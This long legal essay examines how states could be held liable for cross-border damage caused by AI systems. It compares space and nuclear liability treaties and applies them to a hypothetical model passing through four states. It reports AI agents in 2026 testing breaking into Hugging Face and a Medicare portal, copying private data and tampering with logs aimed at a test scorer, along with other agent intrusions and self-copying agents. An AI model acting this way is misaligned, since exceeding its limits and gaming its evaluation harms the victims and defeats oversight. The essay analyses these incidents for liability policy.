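A state can breach international law even without an AI treaty. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Courts have since confirmed duties of prevention, under which a state should also assess risks and cooperate with the countries they threaten. An article at Just Security argues more generally that international law already applies to AI, including the rule against interfering in another state's affairs, but concedes that international law has notoriously few means of enforcement.

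For a new technology, it matters a great deal how much a state must know before it has to act. The seabed chamber held that a state fails in its duty of care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when scientific evidence is insufficient. The ruling concerned mining, but the chamber considered this precautionary approach part of the general duty of sponsoring states.

American officials could say that they had no particular warning before the Medicare intrusion, but that excuse gets weaker with every incident that becomes public. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, lists several others. OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Anthropic acknowledged that an early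 version of its Claude model had hacked three companies during training, and reported a fourth incident in September. A government that left such tests unsupervised in 2027 would find it hard to claim ignorance.

In the post, Tsvetelina van Benthem raises a different problem about AI that a state runs itself. A government's defensive system might attack computers in another country without its operators' knowledge. Van Benthem asks whether the duty to respect sovereignty requires intent or some other state of mind. If it doesn't, a government might breach that duty through its own AI without meaning any harm, and the victim would have something close to a strict rule without a new treaty. That would not help Australia if a private company's agent caused the damage. Some governments also dispute whether sovereignty is a separate rule.

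### The reply from supporters of strict liability

A duty of care does little for a victim who cannot prove that the state neglected it. The 2001 articles let a government withhold information that is vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The government must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. The evidence Australia would need most, a frontier developer's test records, could fall under any of these exceptions.

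If the two governments failed to agree within six months on another way to settle their dispute, either could ask for an impartial fact-finding commission. But its findings would not bind them, and the articles give no one the power to compel the American government to hand over OpenAI's files. Even with the files, Australia would have to show that better supervision would have prevented the intrusion. That would be difficult because OpenAI itself took about two months to notice it.

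International courts can reduce this problem. In Corfu Channel, Britain could not search Albanian territory for proof that Albania knew about the mines, so the court let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. It concluded that Albania must have known, given how closely it watched the channel. But American officials do not watch AI companies' servers that closely. A court might find it harder to infer that they knew of a dangerous test, and a rule that depends on knowledge could reward a government for not monitoring the companies.

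The other part of the reply is that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for frontier AI. The legal scholar L. F. E. Goldie made this argument about nuclear power and spaceflight in the 1960s. According to *Standards of Liability*, Goldie thought strict liability suited new technologies partly because their dangers are hard to foresee, which makes it hard to say how much care is enough. Strict liability would also let a valuable activity go ahead even if no amount of care could make it safe, as long as the people it harmed were compensated.

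The Commission had the same difficulty with familiar industries. Members disagreed over whether to define due diligence precisely or leave it flexible, and several governments thought it had no definite meaning outside a particular context. The usual solution is to look at what competent companies do, but for AI that could excuse almost everybody. If several leading laboratories lose control of agents during tests, a government can say that its developers were no worse than the rest.

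Reversing the burden of proof would address much of this. A treaty could presume that the state had been careless unless it opened the records and showed what its inspectors had done. Governments refused to accept even Barboza's presumption of knowledge, a milder version of the same idea. But their objections were strongest for poor countries hosting foreign factories, so a treaty could apply the presumption only to states where companies train frontier models.

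One advantage of a care standard over strict liability is that a state can breach it before anyone is hurt. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled that Uruguay had wrongly failed to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising pulp mills on the river between them. Argentina could not have won under strict liability, because the court found no breach of Uruguay's duties to protect the river and no resulting injury. But Argentina received only a declaration that Uruguay had broken its obligation. Such a ruling might be useful to a country that wants AI tests abroad to be safer, but it would not compensate a hospital that has already lost its records.

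### Whether governments would sign a treaty

Lawyers disagreed in 2026 about whether a treaty is the right instrument for AI. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings make it urgent to regulate AI through international law. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, and Beatrice Walton argued in 2017 that states already owe compensation for some cyber attacks. The regulation they urge would also affect compensation, because each safety rule that governments agreed on would give a victim state a definite standard for judging another government's conduct.

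*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) is more sceptical that treaties could or should regulate a technology that may end up almost everywhere. It recommends narrower agreements on particular problems, such as armed conflict. This argument counts against a general AI treaty more than against a liability treaty. The 1972 convention made states liable for damage without regulating how rockets were built, and an agreement on paying for cross-border damage could likewise avoid regulating most uses of AI.

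In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and lets governments add detailed protocols later. They would include specific obligations from the start only where states already agree. States probably do not yet agree on liability, so it would have to wait for a protocol. Space law developed in much this way between 1967 and 1972. Villalobos and Maas also warn against copying institutions from other fields based on a loose analogy, which applies to copying the Space Liability Convention.

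China and the United States matter most. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country in the race between them. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier models can be verified and independently audited. If they are right, the audits could supply both the agreed standard and the evidence that victims now lack, which would make a care standard much more useful. However, restraint is easier to agree on than compensation, because it limits both rivals equally, while a duty to pay falls more heavily on the country whose models escape more often.

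China has shown more interest in new institutions. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose an international AI body, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. But such a body need not deal with compensation, and China's absence from the nuclear liability treaties is a poor sign. In Washington, Bessent and Sacks would rather rely on existing liability law, which applies to companies. Neither government therefore looks ready to accept strict liability for itself. A duty to license and inspect developers and report their accidents seems the most that either might accept soon.

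Governments can change their positions when they want something in return. China joined the Space Liability Convention only in December 1988, sixteen years after the convention opened for signature. That same month, it signed an agreement with the United States on liability for satellite launches because it wanted to launch American-made satellites for paying customers. Countries that buy AI services could similarly admit frontier models only from states that accept liability for them. Australia would have little leverage alone, since a developer could give up the Australian market at modest cost, but the European Union might have enough.

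## Which state would answer for software that can be copied

A rocket launch happens once, in a place that other governments can identify, and a nuclear reactor stays where it was built. The Space Liability Convention can therefore tie liability to the launch, and the Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions can tie it to a licensed plant. An AI model has no comparable event or place, because its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are a computer file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it or pass it on without the developer's help.

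The choice of rule for deciding which state is liable matters little while a company keeps a model on computers it controls. OpenAI both trained and ran the models that broke into Hugging Face, so under most rules a foreign victim would claim against the United States. The dispute is mainly about weights that have left the developer's control.

When the Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025, it counted more than 300 million downloads of the Qwen family and over 100,000 modified versions by other developers. Downloads are not the same as users, and the figures are more than a year and a half old, but they give an idea of how widely published weights spread. Some people who modify models remove the safeguards. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite a version of an open-weight OpenAI model from which members of the public have removed most of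 the guardrails.

Developers also lose control of weights they meant to restrict. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them.

### One model and four states

Suppose a developer in state A trains a capable model and publishes its weights. A firm in state B downloads them, removes the safeguards, and trains the model further to find weak points in computer networks. The firm rents servers in state C and sets the model to work on a customer's network. The model goes beyond that network, enters the networks of hospitals and banks in state D, and causes $2 billion of damage before anyone stops it.

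Assume that all four states have joined a liability treaty and that D can prove what happened. Who owes D the money depends on the rule in the treaty. There are four main candidates:

- a release rule, under which the state where the developer first released the model pays;
- a joint rule, under which every state that contributed is liable for the whole sum;
- a last-holder rule, under which the last company authorised to hold the model pays, with its state behind it;
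- a location rule, under which the state where the model was running pays.

The release rule is the closest to space law, and under it A would owe D the full $2 billion. D's claim would be simple, because developers normally put their names on the models they publish. A's government would have a strong reason to require testing before publication, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. But the governments of B and C would have no financial reason to act. If the firm in B removed safeguards, A would pay for the resulting damage, even though it had not made the changes and might not know about them.

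Space law has a milder version of this problem. A state that launches a satellite remains a launching state even if the owner sells the satellite to a foreign company, and the sale does not make the buyer's state a launching state. In 2003 the Netherlands told the United Nations that it accepted responsibility for supervising satellites that a Dutch company had acquired in orbit, but that it was not their launching state. The original launching state can at least ask for an indemnity before it approves such a sale, whereas a state has no similar opportunity when thousands of strangers download a model.

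The place of first release can be hard to determine. A Chinese developer may have trained a model on rented computers in another country, then uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, an American company. If an AI treaty copied space law's definition of a launching state, which includes any state whose territory or facility is used for the launch, the United States could be liable for the Chinese model because an American website had hosted it. Some developers also merge two models by averaging their weights, so the resulting model has two origins.

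A government that faced unlimited liability for every published model might forbid publication altogether. A ban would make some accidents less likely, but it would also hurt people who had done nothing dangerous. A university or hospital in a poor country, for example, can run an open-weight model on its own machines without paying a foreign company or sending patients' records abroad. Developers that wanted to keep publishing might move to a country outside the treaty.

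Under the joint rule, D could demand the whole $2 billion from A, B or C, just as the victim of a falling satellite can from any launching state. Suppose a tribunal later sets A's share at 20 per cent ($400 million), B's at 50 per cent ($1 billion) and C's at 30 per cent ($600 million). D would probably have claimed from whichever state was richest and most likely to pay. If that state was A, and B then refused to contribute, A would recover $600 million from C and lose $1.4 billion, three and a half times its share.

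This rule is the safest for D, which needs only one of the three states to be able and willing to pay. It gives all three a reason to supervise their companies and to press one another to do so. But it is unfair, because a state with a minor part in the accident can end up paying most of the bill. The treaty would also have to define what counts as a contribution. The country that made the chips contributed something, as did the country whose company hired the firm in B, but few governments would sign a treaty that made them liable for contributions like these.

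Courts sometimes accept this kind of unfairness when they cannot tell who was responsible. Arbel and colleagues mention a paternity case in Brazil in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither man would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support, although one of them was not the father.

Nuclear law also uses joint liability when more than one operator is liable, but caps what each pays. If A's developer and the firm in B were each liable for up to $700 million, roughly the minimum in the Paris Convention, D's victims could recover a total of $1.4 billion, leaving $600 million of their losses uncompensated.

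### The last authorised holder

More often, nuclear law makes a single operator liable. If fuel has passed through several plants and causes damage while it is in one of them, only that plant's operator is liable. If the fuel is outside any plant at the time, the liable operator is the one whose plant last held it, or one that has since taken responsibility for it. Article 5 of the Paris Convention, as given in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency compilation on transport, sets out these rules.

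In the invented case, the firm in B took charge of the weights and changed them, so it appears to be the last holder. If the treaty set the firm's liability at $700 million and the firm had $50 million of insurance and no other assets, State B would have to add $650 million, and $1.3 billion of the damage would remain unpaid.

This result puts the cost on the company that removed the safeguards, which seems fairer than charging the developer. B's government would want to know which of its firms were doing such work and whether they were insured. But A's developer could escape liability by publishing a dangerous model, and victims would then depend for compensation on whichever small firm had downloaded it. This is close to Tran's objection to channelling.

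A stricter definition of "authorised" changes the result. In nuclear law, liability passes only to an operator that a public authority has recognised. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), an operator that sends material away must prove that another operator has taken over. A's developer could not prove this if the firm in B had only clicked on a download link. The developer would remain the last authorised holder, and A would guarantee payment. For open-weight models, the nuclear rule would then make the same state answerable as the space rule, except that the developer would pay first and the total would be capped.

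An AI treaty would have to depart from nuclear law if B had not joined it. Under the convention, an operator that sends nuclear material to someone in a non-member country stops being liable once the carrier has unloaded it there. WNTI's *Nuclear Liability in Transport* (2026), a guide from an industry body, shows that the rules on transferring liability between operators are the same across the nuclear conventions. If the rule on non-members applied to software, A's developer would stop being liable once the download in B finished, and D would have no claim under the treaty. The developer should therefore remain liable until a licensed company in a member state takes over.

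The rule for imports is more useful. If an operator in a member state agrees in writing to receive material from a non-member, the operator is liable from the moment the material is loaded for the journey. The drafters considered it vital that victims could always find somebody liable within the treaty's territory. An AI treaty could similarly make a licensed company liable for a foreign model it brings into a member state. That would cover a bank that runs a model from a non-member country on its own servers, but not a criminal who downloads the same model.

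### The state where the model runs

The location rule would make C pay the full $2 billion. Unlike the others, C's government can order the data centre to switch off the servers. It can also inspect the data centre's customer records. If it had to pay for accidents, it would probably make data-centre companies identify their customers and keep staff on hand to stop a dangerous system.

But C earned only rent and some tax revenue from the firm's activity, and data-centre companies normally don't look at what their customers are running. If OpenAI had used servers in Norway for the activity that reached Medicare, Norway would have owed Australia compensation for what an American company's agent did. Countries that attract data centres with cheap electricity would in effect insure other countries' AI industries. They could refuse foreign customers, but a model, unlike a reactor, can be moved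 within hours, so those customers could take theirs to a country outside the treaty.

Nuclear law gives transit countries some protection. If nuclear material crosses a state's territory and the foreign operator's liability limit seems too low, the state can require a higher one, up to the limit for its own operators. C could similarly refuse to let the firm in B rent servers until it had as much insurance as a domestic firm. This would reduce the unfairness only if C knew that the firm was running something dangerous.

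A model can also run in several places at once. Arbel and colleagues point out that even a single conversation with a language model can involve a changing set of chips in data centres on several continents. If copies in C and nine other countries had attacked D together, D would have to prove what each copy did, or the treaty would have to make all ten states jointly liable. The location rule would then no longer pick out one state with the power to stop the damage, which is its main attraction.

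### If the weights were stolen

Now suppose that A's developer kept the weights secret and hackers in B stole a copy. As before, they alter the model and run it in C, and it causes $2 billion of damage in D.

| Rule | Who owes D after publication | Who owes D after theft |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A, for $2 billion | A, for $2 billion, if the treaty treats theft as space law treats hijacking |
| Joint | A, B and C, each for the whole $2 billion | The same three states, if hosting the hackers counts as B's contribution |
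| Last holder | The firm in B and then B, up to $700 million; or A's developer and then A, if only licensed firms count | A's developer and then A, up to $700 million |
| Location | C, for $2 billion | C, for $2 billion |

Under space law, the launching state must pay for damage caused by its satellite even if someone else has taken it over, unless the hijackers were acting for the claimant. On the same principle, A would still be liable if the hackers were working for B, but not if they were working for D, the claimant.

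No hijacked satellite is known to have caused damage on the ground, but one could. A commission that advises the US Congress reported in 2011 that intruders twice gained enough access to NASA's Terra satellite in 2008 to command it, though they issued no commands.

Some lawyers consider this rule a loophole. A hostile government could take over another country's satellite, crash it into a third country, and leave the launching state liable. The launching state might refuse to pay because it had done nothing wrong. These critics prefer the law of the sea, under which a state that captures a ship in war becomes responsible for it. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) draws the same contrast in a note, which says that piracy or other hostile activity on the high seas may free a state from responsibility.

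If responsibility followed control in this way, the hackers would answer for the $2 billion, and so would B if they were working for its government. This rule would benefit A but leave D worse off, because hackers rarely have $2 billion, B would probably deny any connection with them, and D would have to prove one. D also had no way to protect A's weights, whereas A could have required its developer to guard them. The better solution is for A to pay D first and then pursue B for breaking international law, if A can prove that B was behind the theft.

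Nuclear law deals with theft more explicitly. If nuclear material is stolen, lost or abandoned, the operator whose plant it came from remains liable unless another operator has assumed liability. The IAEA explains that the operator cannot use a third person's intervention as a defence, whether or not the operator could have foreseen and avoided it. Under this rule, A's developer would have to pay even if its security had been excellent.

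A nuclear operator can recover its losses from an individual who meant to cause the damage, but not from that person's employer. Under the same rule for AI, the developer could sue a malicious hacker, but not the intelligence agency the hacker worked for. It might not be able to sue a thief who only wanted to sell the weights, because the rule requires intent to cause damage. State A could still claim against State B, because the nuclear conventions don't affect claims between states.

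The original Vienna Convention, the *1963 Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963), also limits how long victims can sue the operator. They normally have ten years from the incident, but if the material was stolen, they must also sue within twenty years of the theft. If material stolen in 2027 caused damage in 2040, their rights would expire in 2047 instead of 2050. A shorter limit might be enough for AI, because a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones that defenders can use to protect their systems. Those newer models would give less protection to a clinic that never updates its software.

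The nuclear rule is harder to apply to stolen weights than to stolen plutonium. A theft of plutonium leaves a shortfall in the store, and the police may recover the material. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and even if the police arrest the thief, nobody can be sure that they have found every copy. A fuel rod can also have only one last holder, whereas a thousand people can each hold a copy of the same stolen model.

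The liability limit would cause further trouble. Nuclear law treats a series of occurrences with the same origin as one incident. If radiation leaks from a plant, stops and starts again because of a single fault, the victims share one limit. Suppose ten criminal groups obtained the stolen weights and each caused $2 billion of damage. The developer would argue that the theft was the single origin. If that argument succeeded, $700 million would have to cover $20 billion of damage, or 3.5 cents on the dollar. If each attack counted separately, the victims would get 35 cents on the dollar. An AI treaty should settle this in advance, and counting each attack separately seems more reasonable, since the groups chose their targets independently.

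The location rule works worst after a theft. The hackers might rent servers in C under a false name, or take over thousands of office computers in fifty countries. None of those fifty governments would have profited from the model or had a realistic chance of knowing it was running on their territory.

### Systems that copy, split and merge

So far D has known which model caused the damage and who was running it, but Arbel and colleagues describe a case in which nobody knows either. A household asks its AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in a group of cheap open-weight agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The open-weight agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that authorised the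 connection.

An AI system that can be copied is hard to identify. It may consist of many copies, which may work with models from other companies. Its user can replace the weights, instructions and memory one after another until nothing of the original remains. Some copies exist only for the length of a task. Someone who copies an agent may take the weights alone or its memory as well, so it can be unclear which copy continues the original. Researchers understand too little of what the weights represent to settle this by inspecting them, and comparing behavior may not settle it either, because two copies that behave alike may be pursuing different goals.

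Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's actions to a human or company. "Thick" identification distinguishes one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalise the agent itself, for example by taking away the money and computing power it needs. A treaty on state liability needs only thin identification. D doesn't have to decide whether seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen, as long as it can find the person who set them to work and that person's state.

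Even thin identification is difficult, because anyone who makes or uses an agent risks liability if it causes harm. Even an honest user may therefore prefer that nobody can trace the agent. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

In 2021 Chesterman warned that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. He regards this as a practical difficulty, familiar from cybercrime, rather than a gap in the rules on when a state is responsible. He suggests that a worldwide rule could require the conduct of AI systems to remain traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. He imagines an international AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would help enforce such requirements.

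Chesterman calls the Space Liability Convention an interesting model but does not propose a version for AI. In his account, states A, B and C would owe state D nothing without a treaty, as long as they had taken due care and warned D of the harm.

His traceability requirement would help with companies that want to obey the law, but much less with thieves, who would ignore it. The holder might also turn out to be a shell company in a state outside the treaty, and D would then know whom to blame but receive nothing. A liability treaty therefore needs a fallback for when nobody can identify the holder or make it pay. Nuclear law has one for lost and stolen material: the last operator remains liable even if the thief is never found. For AI, the equivalent of that operator would be A's developer, backed by A.

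### Registration, licensing and other substitutes for a launch

Governments could try to make the training run the event that determines which state is liable for an AI system, as the launch does for a space object. States register their space objects with the United Nations under a 1975 convention, giving details such as the launching state, the date and place of launch, and the orbit. A comparable register of large training runs could record the developer, its home state, the location of the computers and the amount of computation.

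The European Union's AI Act already requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. This safety rule does not make anyone liable for damage, but a liability treaty could use the same kind of notice to establish which state answers for a model.

After publication, the registration record would still show that the model came from A, but not who altered a particular copy. A threshold based on computation makes this worse, because altering a model usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. Suppose A's developer used 10²⁶ operations to train the model, and the firm in B used 10²², a ten-thousandth as many, to remove the safeguards. The firm would fall far below any threshold meant for large training runs. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally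 becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computation, which here would be over 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

A threshold for modifications should therefore depend on what the company changed. Removing safeguards, or training a model to attack networks, could require registration however little computation it took. Criminals would ignore this requirement, though honest security firms would comply. The general threshold would also need frequent revision, because developers can give a small model some of a large model's abilities by training it on the large model's answers. The Vienna Convention offers a precedent by allowing a state to exclude small quantities of nuclear material from the rules, but only within limits that the IAEA's board sets and periodically reviews.

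Licensing data centres would help more with models that have already escaped. Arbel and colleagues compare copied weights without computing power to "DNA in a test tube", because the weights can't do anything until somebody runs them. The most capable models need expensive servers, so a government that licensed data centres and made them verify their customers could identify many of the people running such models, regardless of who had published or stolen the weights.

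The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. If the firm in B had rented American servers, the identity check would have covered it, but the reporting duty might not have, because the firm was mostly running a finished model, not training one.

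A licensing system could also borrow from nuclear transport. Before an international shipment, the operator must give the carrier a certificate from its insurer stating who is liable and the amount and duration of cover. The insurer cannot later dispute what the certificate states. A data centre in C could require a similar certificate from customers before letting them run a powerful model. If the data-centre company accepted a customer without one, the treaty could make the company share the liability, with C paying if the company could not. This would be fairer to C than the pure location rule, because C would pay only when one of its companies had broken a clear rule.

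This repair fails for small open-weight models and for large ones in countries outside the system. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models. It designed the smaller one to run on devices with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Running it requires no data centre, so there is nothing to license. A model on a laptop is less likely than one on a rack of servers to cause $2 billion of damage, so this gap matters more for ordinary break-ins than for catastrophes.

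Marking weights would help mainly with models that a developer shares with a few customers. The developer can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, and later test a suspected copy by asking it that question. If each customer's copy had a different mark, the developer could use the answer to identify the last authorised holder of a leaked copy.

A mark on a published model shows where the model came from but not who used it, because everyone downloads the same file. Anyone with the file can also retrain the model until the mark disappears. If the hackers have shut the model down, investigators in D may be unable to query it and have only a record of what it did in the hospitals' computers.

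Arbel and colleagues propose to register the agents themselves. Each agent that does business with the public would have to act through an "A-corp", a company run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people. A public registry would record the owners and the digital keys the company uses to sign its actions. Before dealing with an agent, a bank or data centre would check its credentials in a fraction of a second, as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. Unregistered agents would lose access to legitimate finance, and businesses that failed to check could share liability for harm the agents caused.

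The proposal concerns the liability of owners and AI-run companies, not of states. D could still use the registry to trace the owners and work out which state to approach. Critics of companies run by algorithms worry that such companies would register in the most lenient countries. Arbel and colleagues answer that large economies could make registration a condition of access to their markets and computing power. They also concede that voluntary registration would not protect accident victims, because they never chose to deal with the agent.

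Mandatory registration has a similar limit, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's network through a security flaw bypasses any registration check there. The check would have to happen earlier, when the agent or its owner rented the servers, so the registry would work best together with the licensing of data centres. Neither measure would stop someone who ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

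These measures could make the last-holder rule workable for models that developers keep to themselves or share under contract. The register would identify the developer's state, a written contract would pass liability to a licensed and insured customer, and a mark could help trace a leak. For open-weight models, treaty negotiators would often have to choose between making A pay and leaving the loss with D.

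A compromise between the two could follow the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which limits liability for open-weight models to foreseeable harm within five years. If a treaty set the same limits, A, as the developer's state, would not have to pay for every use of an old model by a stranger. In the invented case, though, A might still owe the full $2 billion. People already strip the safeguards from published models, so A would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the firm in B did.

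## What would count as damage and how it would be traced to an AI system

Even if every government accepted a treaty imposing strict liability for AI, a victim would still have to prove that the treaty covers her kind of loss and that an AI system caused it. This is harder to prove for software than for rockets and reactors, because an AI system can cause large losses without physical damage, and its developer may hold most of the evidence of what it did.

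### What the treaties count as damage

The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), the Space Liability Convention, defines damage as harm to people and property only. It does not mention lost income, harm to the environment, or clean-up costs such as those Canada claimed after the Cosmos 954 crash.

The 1963 Vienna Convention started from much the same list and left other losses to national law. In 1997, after Chernobyl had cost farmers and governments money even where it destroyed nothing, states added five kinds of loss. The IAEA describes them as relating to the environment, preventive measures and economic loss:

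- economic loss that follows from the victim's own injury or property damage;
- the cost of restoring an environment that has suffered significant harm;
- income lost by people who depend on that environment, such as fishermen;
- the cost of reasonable measures to prevent or limit damage, and any further damage those measures cause;
- any other economic loss for which the court's ordinary law allows compensation.

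The revised Paris Convention includes all of these except the last. Under both treaties, victims can recover the added losses only as far as the law of the court hearing the case allows, so a fisherman can recover more for the same loss in one member state than in another.

The loss must also result from radiation, unless it is the cost of preventive measures. If a lorry at a nuclear plant reverses into a visitor's car, the treaty does not apply. An AI treaty would have no physical agent like radiation to refer to, so it would have to describe conduct instead, for example anything an AI system does outside the limits its developer or user set. A claimant would then need to know what those limits were.

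### Which AI harms each definition would cover

The table shows the likely result if an AI treaty copied either definition.

| Harm | Space Liability Convention | 1997 Vienna Protocol and revised Paris Convention |
|---|---|---|
| A power grid fails | Covers deaths and wrecked equipment; lost trade is doubtful | Can also cover income lost through a victim's own injury or property damage |
| An agent deletes data | Only if data count as property | Only if data count as property or, under Vienna, if the court's ordinary law allows the claim |
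| An agent copies secrets | Probably not | Probably not, with the same possible exception under Vienna |
| Engineers find and shut down escaped copies | Disputed | Can cover reasonable costs if the copies threatened damage of a kind the treaty covers |
| A false report moves share prices | No | Almost certainly not |
| People slowly lose skills or trust in the news | No | No |

If an AI agent switched off a city's electricity in winter, the families of people who froze to death and the owner of a burnt-out transformer could recover compensation under either definition. A bakery that lost a day's sales but no equipment would have a much weaker claim. Courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate people who have lost only money, because a single accident can cause small losses to thousands of people.

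This reluctance matters more for software, which can halt a business without damaging anything it owns. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The computers worked again once technicians removed the faulty file. Some space lawyers would count interference that destroys the normal use of property as damage to it. Some of the loss might qualify under that view, but almost none would on a narrower reading.

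The law on deleted data is unsettled. In disputes over insurance policies, one American court held in 2000 that computers had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped their programming, while another held in 2003 that data and software were not tangible property. New European Union rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 let people claim for destroyed or corrupted data, unless the data is used professionally. An AI treaty should not copy that exclusion, under which a family could recover the cost of restoring its photographs but a hospital could not recover the cost of restoring its patients' records.

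The theft of secrets is harder to count as damage, because the owner still has the information and loses only its secrecy. A drug company might lose years of advantage over its rivals while all its property remains intact.

The nuclear definitions are most useful for the cost of stopping an escaped system. Suppose a cloud company finds copies of a runaway agent on its servers in Ireland and switches off a data centre for a day to remove them. The 1997 nuclear rules cover precautions taken before any harm occurs if the threat is "grave and imminent", which the IAEA takes to mean that there are credible grounds to expect a serious release of radiation. The court decides whether the response was reasonable. Customers who lost money during the shutdown might also be able to claim, since the definition includes further damage caused by the precautions. But precautions count only if they guard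 against damage that the treaty covers, so if a data leak is not damage, the cost of preventing one is not recoverable.

There is good reason to leave market losses out of the definition of damage. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American shares briefly lost about $136 billion in value. An AI agent could spread a similar false report. People who sold at the bottom lost money to the buyers, so a state that compensated the sellers would be paying for what was largely a transfer between investors.

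Gradual harm has no clear date or single cause. If pupils learn less because they rely on chatbots, the products of several companies have contributed, and so have the choices of schools and parents. Regulation seems better suited to that problem than a liability treaty.

### The Hugging Face incident under both definitions

According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, its agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and obtained credentials for the company's live systems. They also altered a private repository, though the change never reached a live product. Neither company reported any injury or broken hardware.

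Under space law's definition of damage, Hugging Face's strongest claim would be for the machines it had to rebuild. It could draw on Canada's argument that contamination had made its land unfit for use, because a server under an intruder's control is also unfit for use. The cost of the investigation would be harder to claim, and the loss of secrecy would be the hardest.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Hugging Face spent $1 million on rebuilding machines, $1.5 million on outside investigators and $500,000 on replacing credentials. Under the space definition, Hugging Face might recover the $1 million if it were a foreign company. Under the 1997 Vienna definition, it could argue for the full $3 million, because investigating the intrusion and replacing credentials were reasonable ways to prevent further harm. It would still have to show that the treaty covered that kind of further harm.

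Other victims would have less to claim for. OpenAI reported that in two of the four accounts its models entered on other services, they only read material, so those owners might struggle to identify any loss. Australia would have a similar problem with the Medicare portal, because the United States could admit that OpenAI's agent had opened the files but argue that it had damaged nothing. Australia's best claim would be for the cost of investigating the breach and securing the portal, which the nuclear definitions of damage might cover but the space definition might not.

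The space model also excludes the liable state's own nationals, which is hard to apply when a victim has ties to more than one country. Hugging Face, for example, is an American company with French founders and an office in Paris. In 1970 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not claim for Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. By the same reasoning, France could not claim for Hugging Face's founders, though it could claim for a French customer or for a French subsidiary that suffered its own damage.

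The results for individuals can look arbitrary. If an American company's agent destroyed the computers of an American living in Sydney and a French citizen living in San Francisco, France could claim for the French citizen under the treaty, but no state could claim for the American. The nuclear rule avoids this by treating victims equally, whatever their nationality.

### Tracing the damage to an AI system

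Accidents with rockets and reactors often leave evidence that the victim's government can collect on its own territory. On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Before the Soviet government announced an accident, Swedish scientists concluded from the particles and the wind that one had probably happened at a Soviet reactor. The cause is harder to trace when somebody falls ill decades later, because a cancer caused by fallout usually looks like any other. The IAEA acknowledges that it is difficult to prove or disprove that a nuclear incident caused such an illness.

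An AI intrusion can leave plenty of evidence without revealing which system was responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had a record of more than 17,000 events but still did not know which model was behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about credentials that OpenAI had found in files from its agents' storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without help. In another case, the victim might not find such a clue and the developer might not come forward.

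A developer's own records may also be incomplete or false. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had breached Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined the incident and found that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their actions. The tampering was aimed at the test's automatic scorer rather than at investigators, but a court might have to rely on the same logs.

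OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report omits the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents. A claimant who had to show that the agents had exceeded their limits would need that prompt.

Even complete logs do not settle whether an action legally caused a loss. The legal researcher Nuno Marques distinguishes factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, meaning that the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. OpenAI's agents took private data and copied some of it to public pages. Suppose a criminal had found a password there and used it to empty a company's bank account. The theft would not have happened without the agents, but the company would still have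 to persuade a court that the criminal's decision did not break the chain of causation.

Marques, writing about cyber operations by states themselves, would treat attacks on well-known weaknesses as foreseeable. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented interference might break the chain of causation. This approach would help the company in the example. But a dispute over what a developer could have foreseen resembles the dispute over fault that supporters of strict liability want to avoid.

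### Easing the burden of proof

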